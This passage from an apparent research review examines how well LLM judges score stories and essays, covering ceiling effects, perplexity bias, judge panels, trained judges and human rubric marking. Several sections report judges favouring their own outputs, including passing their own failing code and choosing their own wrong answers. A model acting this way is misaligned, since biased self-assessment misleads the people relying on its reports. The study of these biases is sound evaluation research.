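Readers rated the machine stories clearly higher on authenticity and elaboration, but the differences on the other nine dimensions could easily be due to chance. For creativity the p-value was .569, so a gap as large as the one observed would be common even if the two sets were equally creative. The data are still compatible with a real creativity gap of up to about a third of a point in favor of the machine stories.

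The judge scored the machine stories statistically significantly higher on all 11 dimensions, and Tutone and colleagues conclude that the judge was strongly biased towards machine writing. On average across the dimensions, it rated the machine stories 0.40 points higher, while readers rated them 0.14 points higher. But on creativity the gaps were almost the same, at 0.10 for the judge and 0.11 for readers. Only the judge's gap is significant, because its scores hardly varied. The judge also couldn't have rated the machine stories any higher on creativity, because they already had the maximum score.

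### Why perfect scores cannot rank the models

All 100 machine-written stories scored 5.00 on effectiveness, elaboration, fluency, originality, value and creativity. This is a ceiling effect, in which scores bunch at the top of the scale and hide differences. The five models therefore tie on creativity, each with an average of 5.00. No statistical adjustment can rank them from these scores, and more stories wouldn't help if they also got fives.

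If a judge would give three stories 5.1, 5.8 and 6.5 on a longer scale, all three get a 5 on a five-point scale. Comparing the stories in pairs could still rank them, but the ranking would reflect any bias the judge has.

The judge's prompt may have contributed to the ceiling in its scores. Readers used 5 for an excellent story, but the judge was instructed to reserve it for "clear, strong, unambiguous evidence" of the quality being rated. A competent story can give clear evidence of creativity without being excellent.

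The readers' scores do vary, but they wouldn't produce a reliable ranking either. Each model's 20 stories got about 44 ratings in total, so two models would have to differ by roughly more than half a point for the difference to stand out from chance.

LLM judges can rank story-writing systems when their scores are more spread out. The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) reports that their ratings correlate highly with human judgements of whole systems, but only moderately or weakly with judgements of single stories. This is plausible because averaging partly cancels out random errors on single stories, although it cannot separate systems if the judge gives every story a 5.

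### Agreement about single stories

Tutone and colleagues also checked whether the judge and the readers ranked the human stories similarly. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which compares the order of every possible pair of stories. Without ties, it is

*τ* = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

and the version in the study includes a correction for ties. The highest value was 0.31, for elaboration, and creativity reached 0.23. If there were no ties, these would mean that the judge and the readers agreed on the order of about 66% and 62% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. For surprise the correlation was 0.01, so the judge's scores said nothing about which stories had surprised readers.

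Part of this weak agreement may come from the readers. The average of two or three people's ratings is a noisy measure of what readers in general would think, so even a perfect judge's scores wouldn't correlate highly with it. The judge's scores for human stories were also close to the ceiling. On creativity, the 100 stories together received about 490 of a possible 500 points, which leaves very little variation to correlate with the readers' ratings.

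The judge's creativity ratings also seemed to reflect different qualities from the readers'. The readers' ratings correlated most closely with novelty, originality, surprise, value, effectiveness and authenticity. The judge's correlated most closely with elaboration, which the study defines as richness of detail and depth of development, and had no correlation with surprise. This fits the worry that judges reward a display of detail whether or not the detail achieves anything. It isn't a preference for vagueness, since a generic story could hardly score well on detail. The evidence is thin, however, because so few stories got less than full marks for creativity.

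Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, found similarly weak agreement with more judges. Seven LLM judges and five people rated 200 short Persian literary texts, many only a sentence long. People wrote half of the texts and GPT-3.5 wrote the other half. On creativity, the LLM judges' average correlation with people was 0.339 for the human texts and 0.196 for the machine texts. These are Spearman correlations, which are usually about one and a half times as large as Kendall correlations when both are low, so 0.339 is close to the Kendall correlation of 0.23 for the Reddit stories. On attractiveness, the average was 0.073 for both sets. Modarres and colleagues note that judges trained on readers' choices can do better than judges that only receive a prompt.

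### What else could explain the gap

The readers and the judge may not have been rating the same texts. Gemini 3 Pro translated all the human stories into Italian, while the five models translated their own. Since most readers were native Italian speakers, many probably read the human stories in Gemini's translation, which would have removed any clumsy or misspelled English. If the judge read the English originals, both could have been right, the judge in finding the human stories less fluent and the readers in seeing little difference.

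The human authors were also amateurs. A judge that prefers a competent machine story to a rough Reddit post isn't necessarily biased, and readers in other studies had the same preference. In *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026), people compared pairs of human and machine stories and rated the machine story more enjoyable 67% of the time. One group used a definition of kitsch based on fluency. They enjoyed the machine story more 80% of the time when they found it the kitschier of the two, and 52% of the time when they found the human story kitschier. This suggests that at least some readers enjoy the smoothness that critics object to.

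The human and machine stories also started from different premises. Random selection makes it unlikely that one set had much better premises, but matching them would have removed that source of noise. A more basic problem is that usefulness was defined as whether the story fits the original request, but the printed prompt gave the judge only the story. The judge had to infer the request, which may explain why usefulness got its lowest scores.

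Tutone and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one judge and that other models might be more or less biased. That judge, Llama 3.3, is also much older than the strongest judges available in late 2026, so its perfect scores may not be typical.

### A judge with the opposite problem

An earlier study shows how much the result can change with a different judge, prompt and set of texts. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collected 150 plots by people and 150 by language models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed each plot's strengths and weaknesses, then scored its background, logic, development and originality from 1 to 5. The human plots averaged 2.69 and the machine plots 2.02. People also judged the human plot more creative in 88 of 100 pairs. The machine plots came from a 2024 study, so they were probably weaker than the stories in the newer experiment.

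This judge had no general preference for machine writing, but it was too strict to be much use for identifying creative plots. When Lu and colleagues counted a plot as creative only if it scored at least 4 on both logic and originality, just 3 of the 300 qualified. People wrote all three, but the judge missed the other 147 human plots. Judges gave nearly identical scores to every text with some of the simpler prompts the researchers tried, so the ceiling in the story experiment may be due as much to the prompt as to the judge.

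Lu and colleagues also compared human and LLM scores for research papers and report a correlation of only 0.159. Reviewers for a machine learning conference had scored each paper's contribution, and the LLM scored it from the introduction. The strongest correlation was 0.234, for GPT-4o. These are Pearson correlations, which measure how closely scores follow a straight line, so they aren't directly comparable with the 0.23 for creativity in the story experiment. The researchers had also matched accepted and rejected papers on soundness and presentation, which makes it harder to infer a paper's contribution from its general quality.

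### Predictable text

One explanation for a preference for machine writing is that judges favor text that is familiar to them. Researchers test this with perplexity, the measure of unpredictability that Murugadoss and colleagues compared with prompted scores. A language model reads a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. For a text of *N* tokens,

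perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*)

where each *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and *p*ₙ belongs to the last one. If four tokens had probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/8 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing between four equally likely tokens each time. With probabilities of 1/4, 1/16, 1/16 and 1/64, it is 16.

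In the *Citizen Kane* answers, "storytelling" is much easier to guess after "a masterclass in visual" than "waiter" is after "Kane plays the". A judge that rewarded low perplexity would therefore tend to reward generic prose, even if it had no preference for vagueness itself.

In the story experiment, the judge tended to give higher scores to stories with lower perplexity (more predictable text) on all 11 dimensions. The correlations were moderate for novelty and originality, which is odd because one would expect original stories to be harder to predict. Readers also tended to rate more predictable stories higher on almost every dimension, with correlations of up to −0.23, perhaps because such stories are easier to follow. To show that the judge is biased, a researcher has to show that predictability affects its scores more than people's.

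Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared human and LLM judgments of conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of chatbot answers. They sorted the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers and measured how often people and LLM judges chose each one. Four of six small open judges favored low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did, and so did the Llama 2 and Llama 3 models in a further test. For most of the small judges, the effect was about equally strong whether or not one of the answers was their own. Wataoka and colleagues conclude that models prefer their own text because it is especially familiar to them.

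Llama 3.3 wrote none of the stories it favored, so what Tutone and colleagues call its self-preference is self-preference only in a loose sense. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) points out that a judge from a different model family may still favor machine text because the models learned from overlapping data, and the story experiment fits this idea. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), a study of feedback in education, calls the problem "familiarity bias", and *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that machine reviewers prefer machine-written papers.

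But familiarity can't be the whole explanation. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), where a judge chose between answers in different languages, its preferences correlated with perplexity at only about −0.3 to −0.4, and the judge favored English answers even when the difference in perplexity was the same. Machine text isn't always more predictable, either. Among the plots that Lu and colleagues collected, those written by people had an average perplexity of 7.03 and those written by machines 7.36, with a large overlap. Predictable text also tends to have other features, such as correct spelling, and none of these studies changed perplexity while keeping everything else the same.

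### Self-preference or better answers?

A model that prefers its own answers may be right to do so. In the Chatbot Arena data, GPT-4 agreed with 94.5% of the human votes for its own answers but only 42.5% of the votes against them. This gap may overstate GPT-4's bias, because people preferred its answer in 88% of these pairs. If its answers were that much better, an unusually large share of the votes against them may have been mistakes or close calls.

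Tasks with known answers avoid this problem. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used maths, factual questions and code, and looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer to a maths problem, it was right about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose that answer 86% of the time. Strong models made fewer mistakes than weak ones but were more likely to choose their own answer when it was wrong.

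Even that may not be bias towards the model's own text. A model that can't solve a problem will also have trouble judging other models' solutions. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this. They replaced the judge's poor answer with a poor answer by another model to the same question, and calculated

self-preference = probability of choosing its own poor answer − probability of choosing the other model's poor answer

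On factual questions, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 62.0% chance of winning on average and other models' wrong answers 42.7%. Subtracting the second figure from the first leaves 19.3 points of self-preference. Llama-3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers 35.5%, and the same subtraction left 0.3 points. Over 37,448 comparisons from repeats of four earlier studies, this control accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference.

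The control removed about 99% of the effect on maths problems but only 79% on general requests to chatbots, which are closer to essays. Those requests came from *Beyond the Surface* (2025), a study of self-preference on open-ended tasks. The control relied on three other language models to identify poor answers. If those models favoured the same kinds of answers as the judge, the control could have missed part of the bias or misclassified good answers.

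Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared answers of roughly equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored answers by 20 models from 0 to 10, and the researchers treated two answers as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points. They then measured how much more often a judge chose its own answer than general biases, such as sensitivity to answer order, would predict. More capable models were often no fairer, and some were less fair. Asking judges to compare answers on one dimension at a time reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

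The study's weak point is its definition of equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini differed by an average of 0.54 points per answer, more than twice the margin for calling two answers equal. Yang and colleagues had three experts group 1,000 answers by quality, choosing cases that were hard to tell apart. The experts' groups matched the automatic classification for 79.8% of pairs. This is reasonable support for the classification, but some "equal" pairs may still differ in quality.

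Splitting a grade into separate yes-or-no criteria doesn't remove self-preference either. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had judges predict whether programs would pass particular tests. On tests that the programs failed, GPT-5 wrongly predicted that its own code would pass 38.0% of the time, compared with 1.9% for code from other model families. Its own failures may have been harder to spot, but GPT-5 was still 5 to 12 times as lenient with its own code when the researchers compared it with code from three strong models on tests that both programs had failed.

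The results were more mixed on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria that often require judgement. GPT-5 again favored its own answers, and self-preference distorted the models' overall scores by up to 10 points out of 100. But the two Llama 4 models graded their own answers more strictly than those from other model families, so being a Llama model doesn't by itself explain the perfect scores in the story experiment.

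Pombal and colleagues also checked whether familiarity could explain self-preference. They took the outputs that were most predictable to each of nine open judges and compared how often the judges wrongly passed their own and other models' work. The judges were about 1.5 times as lenient with their own code as with other models' code, and 1.03 times as lenient with their own medical answers, but no more lenient with their own work on a test of following instructions. So some self-preference remains even when all the outputs are highly predictable, but it is tiny for the medical answers, which are the closest of the three to open-ended writing.

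## Panels of judges and judges trained on readers' choices

If each LLM judge has its own faults, one remedy is to average the scores of several judges. Another is to train a judge on the choices of people whose taste seems worth copying. Researchers have tried both, mostly on stories, news summaries and chatbot answers.

### What averaging removes

A panel helps when its members make different mistakes. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs*, had LLM judges rate machine-written news summaries and checked whether they found the poor ones, defined as those that developers of summarization systems had rated 3 or lower out of 5. GPT-4 tended to mark down very short summaries, while Llama 3 70B marked down long ones. Claude Sonnet sometimes gave accurate summaries low accuracy scores because they had no central theme.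 Averaging the three judges' scores dilutes each quirk.

The table shows the judges' F1 scores for finding poor summaries. F1 combines the share of flagged summaries that were poor with the share of poor summaries that the judge flagged, and a perfect score is 1. The strong panel is the three models above, and the weak panel is GPT-3.5, Prometheus and a Mistral model.

| Aspect | Strong panel: best member | Strong panel: average | Weak panel: best member | Weak panel: average |
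|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Consistency with the article | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Fluency | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Relevance | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.45 |

The strong panel beat its best member on every aspect, but only by 0.02 or 0.03, and the weak panel gained almost nothing. Crowd workers' averaged ratings did worse than either panel on all four aspects, so a panel of people isn't automatically better.

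Averaging can't remove a mistake that all the judges make. Suppose each judge's score for an essay is again quality plus a bonus for polish plus noise, and that all the judges give the same essay the same bonus while the noise differs from judge to judge. Let quality and the noise both have a standard deviation of 10 points, and let the bonus vary from essay to essay with a standard deviation of 7, unrelated to quality. This is how closely the panel's average would correlate with quality:

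| Judges | No bonus for polish | Shared bonus for polish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| 100 | over 0.99 | 0.82 |

Without the shared bonus, the correlation between a panel's average score and true quality approaches 1 as the panel grows, but with the bonus it never exceeds 0.82. The bonus also raises the correlation between any two judges' scores from 0.50 to 0.60, so a researcher who looked only at agreement would conclude that the biased panel was better.

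That makes published agreement figures harder to interpret. In *One Model, Many Modes*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) had five LLM judges score responses to 95 open-ended requests. A small Qwen model had written ten responses to each request, using prompts designed to make them varied. The judges rated each response from 1 to 5 for quality and for novelty, meaning how far it departed from what the model normally writes. They also rated the diversity of each set of ten.

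| Dimension | Krippendorff's alpha | All five scores identical | All five within one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 0.654 | 8.0% | 62.9% |
| Quality | 0.586 | 6.8% | 53.3% |
| Diversity | 0.392 | 5.3% | 38.9% |

On this chance-corrected scale, where 1 is perfect agreement, the judges agreed moderately on quality and novelty and poorly on diversity. Much of the disagreement on quality arose because some judges scored more generously than others. When two judges compared the same two responses, they had opposite preferences in only 3% to 8% of cases. Averaging the judges' scores handles differences in generosity quite well.

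Four of the five judges were OpenAI models and the fifth was Gemini 3 Flash. On diversity, the OpenAI judges agreed moderately with each other but only weakly with Gemini, so the panel's average would mostly reflect one company's models. The judges did not split this way on quality. Chen and colleagues point out that agreement among LLM judges shows consistency, not correctness, so the alpha of 0.586 could partly reflect a shared tendency to score polished prose higher.

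### How many votes a panel is worth

To separate shared errors from shared insight, researchers need trusted labels. If *n* judges make errors with an average correlation of *ρ*, a formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent judges they are worth:

effective number of judges = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied this to pairs of chatbot answers with a known better answer. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.206, so the panel was equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206), or about 3.5, independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges, and at that correlation even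 a hundred judges would be equivalent to about 1.8.

Choosing judges from different companies made little difference to how correlated their errors were. The average correlation was 0.42 between strong models from different companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models.

Some of this correlation may come from wrong labels, since accurate judges would all be marked wrong on the same mislabeled pairs. If 4% of the labels were wrong, three judges with 92% measured accuracy and otherwise unrelated errors would show a correlation of nearly 0.5. Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the labels at random and found that the correlation hardly changed. But they report this check for the ten weaker judges, which made so many errors of their own that a few wrong labels mattered much less.

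More independent votes don't guarantee better verdicts either. Adding five small open models to six strong ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a second set of pairs, about safety, the mixed panel was right more often, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found even less independence among nine judges from seven model families. The judges answered questions about language, such as whether one sentence follows from another, and the answer chosen by a majority of 100 people counted as correct. On the main set of 1,000 questions, the panel was equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, although nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never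 be unanimously wrong. The panel scored slightly higher than the best single judge on one set of questions (72.0% against 71.8%) and lower on two others (77.7% against 84.2%, and 88.7% against 91.2%).

This seems to contradict the gains strong panels made on news summaries, but those panels had three judges of similar ability with different quirks. In a larger panel of mixed ability, weaker judges can outvote the best one. Kohli also used the right answers to identify the best judge afterwards. Someone scoring film essays usually doesn't know which judge is best, so a panel at least protects them from relying on a bad one alone.

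Asking one judge repeatedly helps much less than asking different judges. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, repeated votes by the same Qwen3 judge correlated at 0.94 to 0.97, so five votes gave barely more information than one.

These shared errors make weak evidence of a difference between AI models look strong when each judge's vote is counted as a separate observation. A researcher who has ten judges score 100 essays has 100 observations rather than 1,000. Hossain and colleagues compared better and worse answers in random samples of 100 pairs, once counting every vote separately and once counting each pair only once. On one kind of question, 28% of the samples showed a significant difference only when every vote was counted separately.

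All these figures are calculated as if the labels were correct, so they don't measure any preference for polished prose that the judges share with the people who made the labels. A panel's effective number of judges would therefore mean little for film essays unless people who knew the films made the labels.

### A judge trained on forum votes

Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *LitBench*, took readers' choices from r/WritingPrompts, the Reddit forum that also supplied the human stories for Tutone and colleagues. Users there vote for the stories they like. Raw vote counts are misleading, because a story posted early has more time to collect votes and longer stories tend to win. The researchers therefore built their pairs in several steps:

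1. They kept stories with at least 10 upvotes and dropped very short and very long ones.
2. They paired stories only if the vote counts differed by at least 25%.
3. They required the winner to be the later of the two, so that it couldn't have won through longer exposure.
4. They removed pairs until winners were shorter as often as longer, and by similar amounts. Before this step, the winner was the longer story in 65% of pairs.

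The 2,480 test pairs use stories from 2023 onwards, and the 43,827 training pairs use older stories. This split makes it less likely that the models had already seen the test stories.

The corrections mattered more than the amount of data. A small model trained on 395,000 pairs not corrected for posting time agreed with the test votes only about 65% of the time. Trained on over a million pairs corrected for time but not length, it reached about 70%, but it usually picked the longer story.

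The best untrained judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the votes on 73% of the test pairs. GPT-4.1 reached 70%, and the smallest open models reached 58% to 60%. The researchers then trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to score each story, using the Bradley–Terry formula to push the winner's score above the loser's. It agreed with the votes 78% of the time. A Qwen model trained to name the better story did about equally well, but models trained to write out reasons first reached only 72%. The untrained judges date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do as well as the trained models.

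It's less clear what the 78% agreement measures. Voters voted for stories they had come across and liked, so few can have compared the two stories in a pair. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that votes also depend on humor, social dynamics, posting time and the author's reputation. They read 50 pairs and found that winners often had a twist, a clever punchline or wordplay, while many losers felt dry or confusing. The losers did not typically contain grammatical errors.

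This suggests that forum readers don't vote for smoothness alone. A story with a surprising idea can win, and it is probably hard for a generic one to stand out among dozens of replies to the same premise. But a punchline is not a mark of good film analysis, and nothing in these votes would train a judge to reward a correct observation about a camera movement. People wrote all the stories in the test, so it also doesn't show whether the trained judge would choose a lively human story over a polished machine one.

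### A judge trained on editors' changes

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, used professional writers instead of forum readers. They started from 1,282 paragraphs that language models had written and professional writers had then edited. Because the editing was meant to improve the drafts, each original and its edited version form a preference pair in which the edited version wins, and no writer has to compare the two. The writers had also scored each paragraph from 1 to 10 before and after editing.

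The researchers used 1,000 of these paragraphs for training. They showed each pair in both orders, which gave 2,000 comparisons, and the scores gave another 2,000 examples. The best judge they trained was ModernBERT-Large, a fairly small model that takes text as input and outputs only numbers.

They tested it on the Writing Quality benchmark, which combines five existing collections of paired texts. Each figure in the table is the percentage of pairs in which the judge chose the text labeled better. The detector is Pangram, a commercial program for recognizing AI writing. It chose whichever text looked less like AI. Fein and colleagues ran the LitBench judge on the same benchmark.

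| Collection | Texts compared | Editor-trained judge | LitBench judge | GPT-4o | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | Noted authors and machine imitations | 99.8 | 50.2 | 7.5 | 100.0 |
| Art or Artifice | Stories, mostly by machines | 80.6 | 47.2 | 56.2 | 72.6 |
| LAMP | Machine drafts and edited versions | 72.6 | 47.8 | 37.8 | 56.5 |
| Style Mimic | Noted authors and student imitations | 67.3 | 66.8 | 47.7 | 47.3 |
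| LM Arena | Chatbots' creative writing | 51.0 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 48.4 |
| Average | | 74.3 | 53.1 | 40.9 | 65.0 |

The editor-trained judge's 74% is an average of very different results. It scored almost perfectly on Synthetic Mirror, which always counts the noted author's paragraph as the better one. A judge can get full marks there by spotting machine writing, as the detector did. Without Synthetic Mirror, the editor-trained judge averages 68% and the detector 56%, so the judge had learned something about quality beyond who wrote the text. Part of its success on the LAMP pairs comes from training on paragraphs from the same collection.

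On Synthetic Mirror, GPT-4o chose the machine imitation over the original paragraph by an author such as Alice Munro or Annie Ernaux in 92.5% of pairs. This looks like strong evidence that an LLM judge can prefer polish to distinctive writing, although self-preference may have contributed because GPT-4o had written some of the imitations. But OpenAI's o3 chose the author's paragraph in 67.7% of pairs, and Skywork, a general-purpose reward model, did so in 90.3%.

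The editor-trained judge did no better than guessing on LM Arena, where the labels are chatbot users' votes. The LitBench judge was close to chance on four of the five collections. Forum readers, professional writers and chatbot users evidently reward different things, so a judge trained on one group's choices can't replace another group's judgments.

For film analysis, it matters whether a judge trained on edits learns to value specific claims or only to dislike clichés. An editor who hasn't seen *Citizen Kane* could cut "a haunting portrait of intimacy giving way to silence" from the masterclass answer without being able to add a detail such as the six breakfasts.

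One edit printed in the paper is to a draft about an ultrasound scan, in which the narrator holds a woman's hand. A sentence is labelled as lacking specificity and detail, and the new version adds that she is lying on a table and has a "rounded belly". A fiction writer is free to invent such details, but the same kind of edit to a film analysis could describe something that isn't in the film, and a judge trained on it would learn to reward the addition.

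Another experiment offers some evidence that the judge responds to content. The researchers retrained it with paragraphs by award-winning authors and writing students, then used it to score paragraphs that several language models had written from short and detailed prompts. With prompts of about 30 words, the models' median scores ranged from 4.8 to 6.6 out of 10. With 150 to 200 words of content, the newest models reached about 7.0. The extra content may have made the paragraphs better or only reduced the number of clichés.

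Neither team tested its judge on analytic prose. LitBench contains only stories, and the Writing Quality benchmark consists mostly of fiction and other creative writing. In a separate study with professional writers, Chakrabarty and colleagues tested their judge on non-fiction and marketing texts, but not on essays that analyze a work. The judge's choices in that study matched the writers' preferences less closely on non-fiction than on fiction.

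### When the judge chooses or trains the writer

That study tested the effect of using a judge's score to choose which text a reader gets. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B wrote 100 drafts, and versions of the same models trained to edit produced 20 revisions of each. The editor-trained judge scored the revisions, and the researchers dropped any that scored below the draft. Nine professional writers then ranked sets of three texts without knowing the scores. Each set contained the draft, a randomly chosen revision and the highest-scoring revision, and three of the writers ranked it.

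The average rank, where 1 is best, was 2.26 for the drafts, 2.09 for the random revisions and 1.58 for the top-scoring revisions. Editing alone therefore helped a little, and choosing the top-scoring revision helped much more. In one draft, the writer remembers a late father's faith as a compass, "gently reminding me of where I've been and where I might yet go." The top-scoring revision ends, "I swear I can still hear him now." The judge gave the draft 3.3 and the revision 6.8.

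The judge and the writers preferred the same text in 66% of comparisons. The figure isn't higher partly because revisions of one draft can be almost equally good, and partly because the writers didn't always agree with each other. Agreement was more likely when the judge's scores were further apart. An individual writer chose the higher-scoring text only 55% of the time when the scores differed by half a point or less, but 80% of the time when they differed by more than three points.

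The LitBench judge did less well in a similar test. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 premises, and crowd workers compared the stories that the judge scored highest and lowest. The workers chose the higher-scoring story 56.4% of the time. That is weak for a comparison between the judge's top and bottom picks out of 64, although these stories may have been more alike than the ones on Reddit.

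Choosing the draft with the top score also selects for the judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge's score is quality plus an error, and the two are unrelated and each have a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 20 drafts will score about 2.6 above average, half of it from quality and half from the judge's error. If the error is a taste for polish, the winning draft will be better than average but also more polished than its quality justifies. Generating more drafts increases both the winner's quality and the error in its score.

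Training a model on a judge's scores applies this pressure repeatedly. Even a judge retrained to penalize vagueness could pass its other errors on to the model. Neither Chakrabarty and colleagues nor Fein and colleagues trained a writing model on their judge's scores, so the closest evidence comes from models that went through their developers' usual training.

In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026), Anand, Singh and colleagues compared models before and after post-training, the stage in which developers use example answers and people's preferences to turn a model that only continues text into an assistant. Both versions of each model continued the same openings from news articles, college essays, opinion pieces, scientific abstracts and fiction. The researchers kept only continuations close in length to the human original. The detector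 Pangram classified 9.2% of the continuations from before post-training as AI writing, and 98.5% of those from after it. Another detector, GPTZero, classified 2.9% and 84.5% as AI writing.

In all five kinds of writing, the post-trained models also shared fewer and shorter word sequences with a large collection of human text from before 2023. Part of the difference comes from the prompts, because the post-trained models received an instruction while the others received only the opening. When three pairs of models received identical prompts, post-training still raised the detection rate by 31 to 90 percentage points.

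These results show that post-training gives models a recognizable style, but not that preference scores cause it. Anand and colleagues note that example answers, safety policies and formatting conventions could all contribute. The style isn't necessarily worse, either. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the post-trained continuations far more fluent and relevant than the earlier ones, and a small group of human readers tended to agree.

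Besides having a recognizable style, model responses seem to vary little. In *One Model, Many Modes*, Chen and colleagues sampled ten responses to each request from three post-trained models, and Gemini 3 Flash rated their diversity at 1.92 out of 5 on average. Using ten different system prompts, which are standing instructions to the model, raised this to 3.43, while average quality fell from 3.72 to 3.30. Without human ratings, there is no way to tell whether the unusual responses were actually worse or the judge marked them down for being unfamiliar.

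## School essays marked by human readers

People who mark with a detailed rubric can also score polished machine prose far above students' writing. Park and Han (2026), in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, analyzed the marks for 30 Korean argumentative essays. Such essays are closer to film analysis than stories are, because the writer has to support a case with evidence.

Students wrote six of the 30 essays, two each at elementary, middle and high school level. GPT-4o, Solar, Qwen2 and Llama 3.1 wrote six each, with instructions to write as a student at one of those levels. Three undergraduates majoring in Korean language and literature scored all the essays on 16 criteria, with 40 points for content, 10 for organization and 50 for expression.

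The readers knew what the comparison was about. They had already guessed who wrote 30 other essays, learned the answers and helped write the rubric. They weren't told who wrote the new essays, but they recorded a guess for each one while scoring. Their scores may therefore partly reflect their opinions of AI writing, which could have helped or hurt the machine essays.

These are the average totals out of 100:

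| Reader | Students | GPT-4o | Solar | Qwen2 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.67 | 76.50 | 74.00 | 82.00 | 70.00 |
| 2 | 55.33 | 73.67 | 64.67 | 72.50 | 69.67 |
| 3 | 54.33 | 72.17 | 64.33 | 73.33 | 68.67 |

Every reader scored every model above the students, by margins from 9.33 points (Reader 2 on Solar) to 31.33 points (Reader 1 on Qwen2). But the readers ranked the models differently. Reader 2 ranked GPT-4o first, while the others ranked Qwen2 first, and only Reader 1 ranked Solar above Llama. With six essays per model, one unusual essay could change the order.

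### Where the 18 points came from

Averaged over the three readers, the models scored 71.79 and the students 53.44, a gap of 18.35 points. The table shows the ten criteria most relevant here. The other six together add about 5.3 points to the gap.

| Criterion | Maximum | Students | Models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and standard usage | 10 | 5.28 | 10.00 | +4.72 |
| Suitably formal register | 5 | 1.39 | 4.86 | +3.47 |
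| Paragraph structure | 5 | 2.11 | 4.58 | +2.47 |
| Sentence construction | 10 | 7.00 | 9.15 | +2.15 |
| Sufficient evidence | 5 | 1.89 | 3.94 | +2.06 |
| Depth of evidence | 5 | 1.61 | 3.39 | +1.78 |
| Counterargument | 5 | 1.56 | 2.96 | +1.40 |
| Creative wording | 10 | 1.39 | 0.64 | −0.75 |
| Natural Korean phrasing | 5 | 3.89 | 2.71 | −1.18 |
| Creative content | 10 | 4.44 | 1.39 | −3.06 |

Spelling and register account for 8.19 points, or 44.7% of the gap. The machine essays got full marks for spelling in all 72 ratings and for register in 70. An essay got full marks for spelling only if fewer than 1% of its words had errors, which is much harder for a ten-year-old than for a language model.

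But the readers also thought the machine essays were better argued. The criteria for staying on topic, holding a consistent position, giving evidence and answering opposing arguments add 9.1 points to the gap, slightly more than spelling and register do.

Expression gets half the points in this rubric, but only 10 of 45 in the official Korean framework that the researchers adapted. Using different weights doesn't remove the gap. It grows to about 21 points if all 16 criteria count equally, partly because the two creativity criteria, where students did better, then count for less, and to about 23 if content, organization and expression count equally.

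The rubric left some room for a writer's own observations. For example, a student arguing against phones in school might write that nobody in her class has played football at lunch since the school allowed phones. A reader could credit this under depth of evidence, worth up to 5 points, or under creative content, which earned either 10 points or none. The rubric had no criterion for whether a claim was true, or whether it was more specific than what anyone could write on the subject.

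Readers gave the students' essays the 10 points for creative content in 8 of 18 ratings, and the models' essays in 10 of 72. This fits the suspicion that the machine essays lacked ideas of their own, but the readers barely agreed on what was creative. Reader 1 gave the students an average of 1.67 out of 10, and Reader 2 gave them 6.67. The readers disagreed even more about natural phrasing. Reader 2 gave GPT-4o's six essays an average of 0 out of 5, and Reader 3 gave them an average of 5.

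Park and Han measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when readers give identical scores. For a single reader's scores, the correlation was 0.605 for the total, 0.185 for creative content, 0.158 for creative wording and 0.091 for natural phrasing. Because readers agreed so little on the last three, the students' lead on those criteria is much less certain than the models' lead on the total.

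### Were the machine essays simply better?

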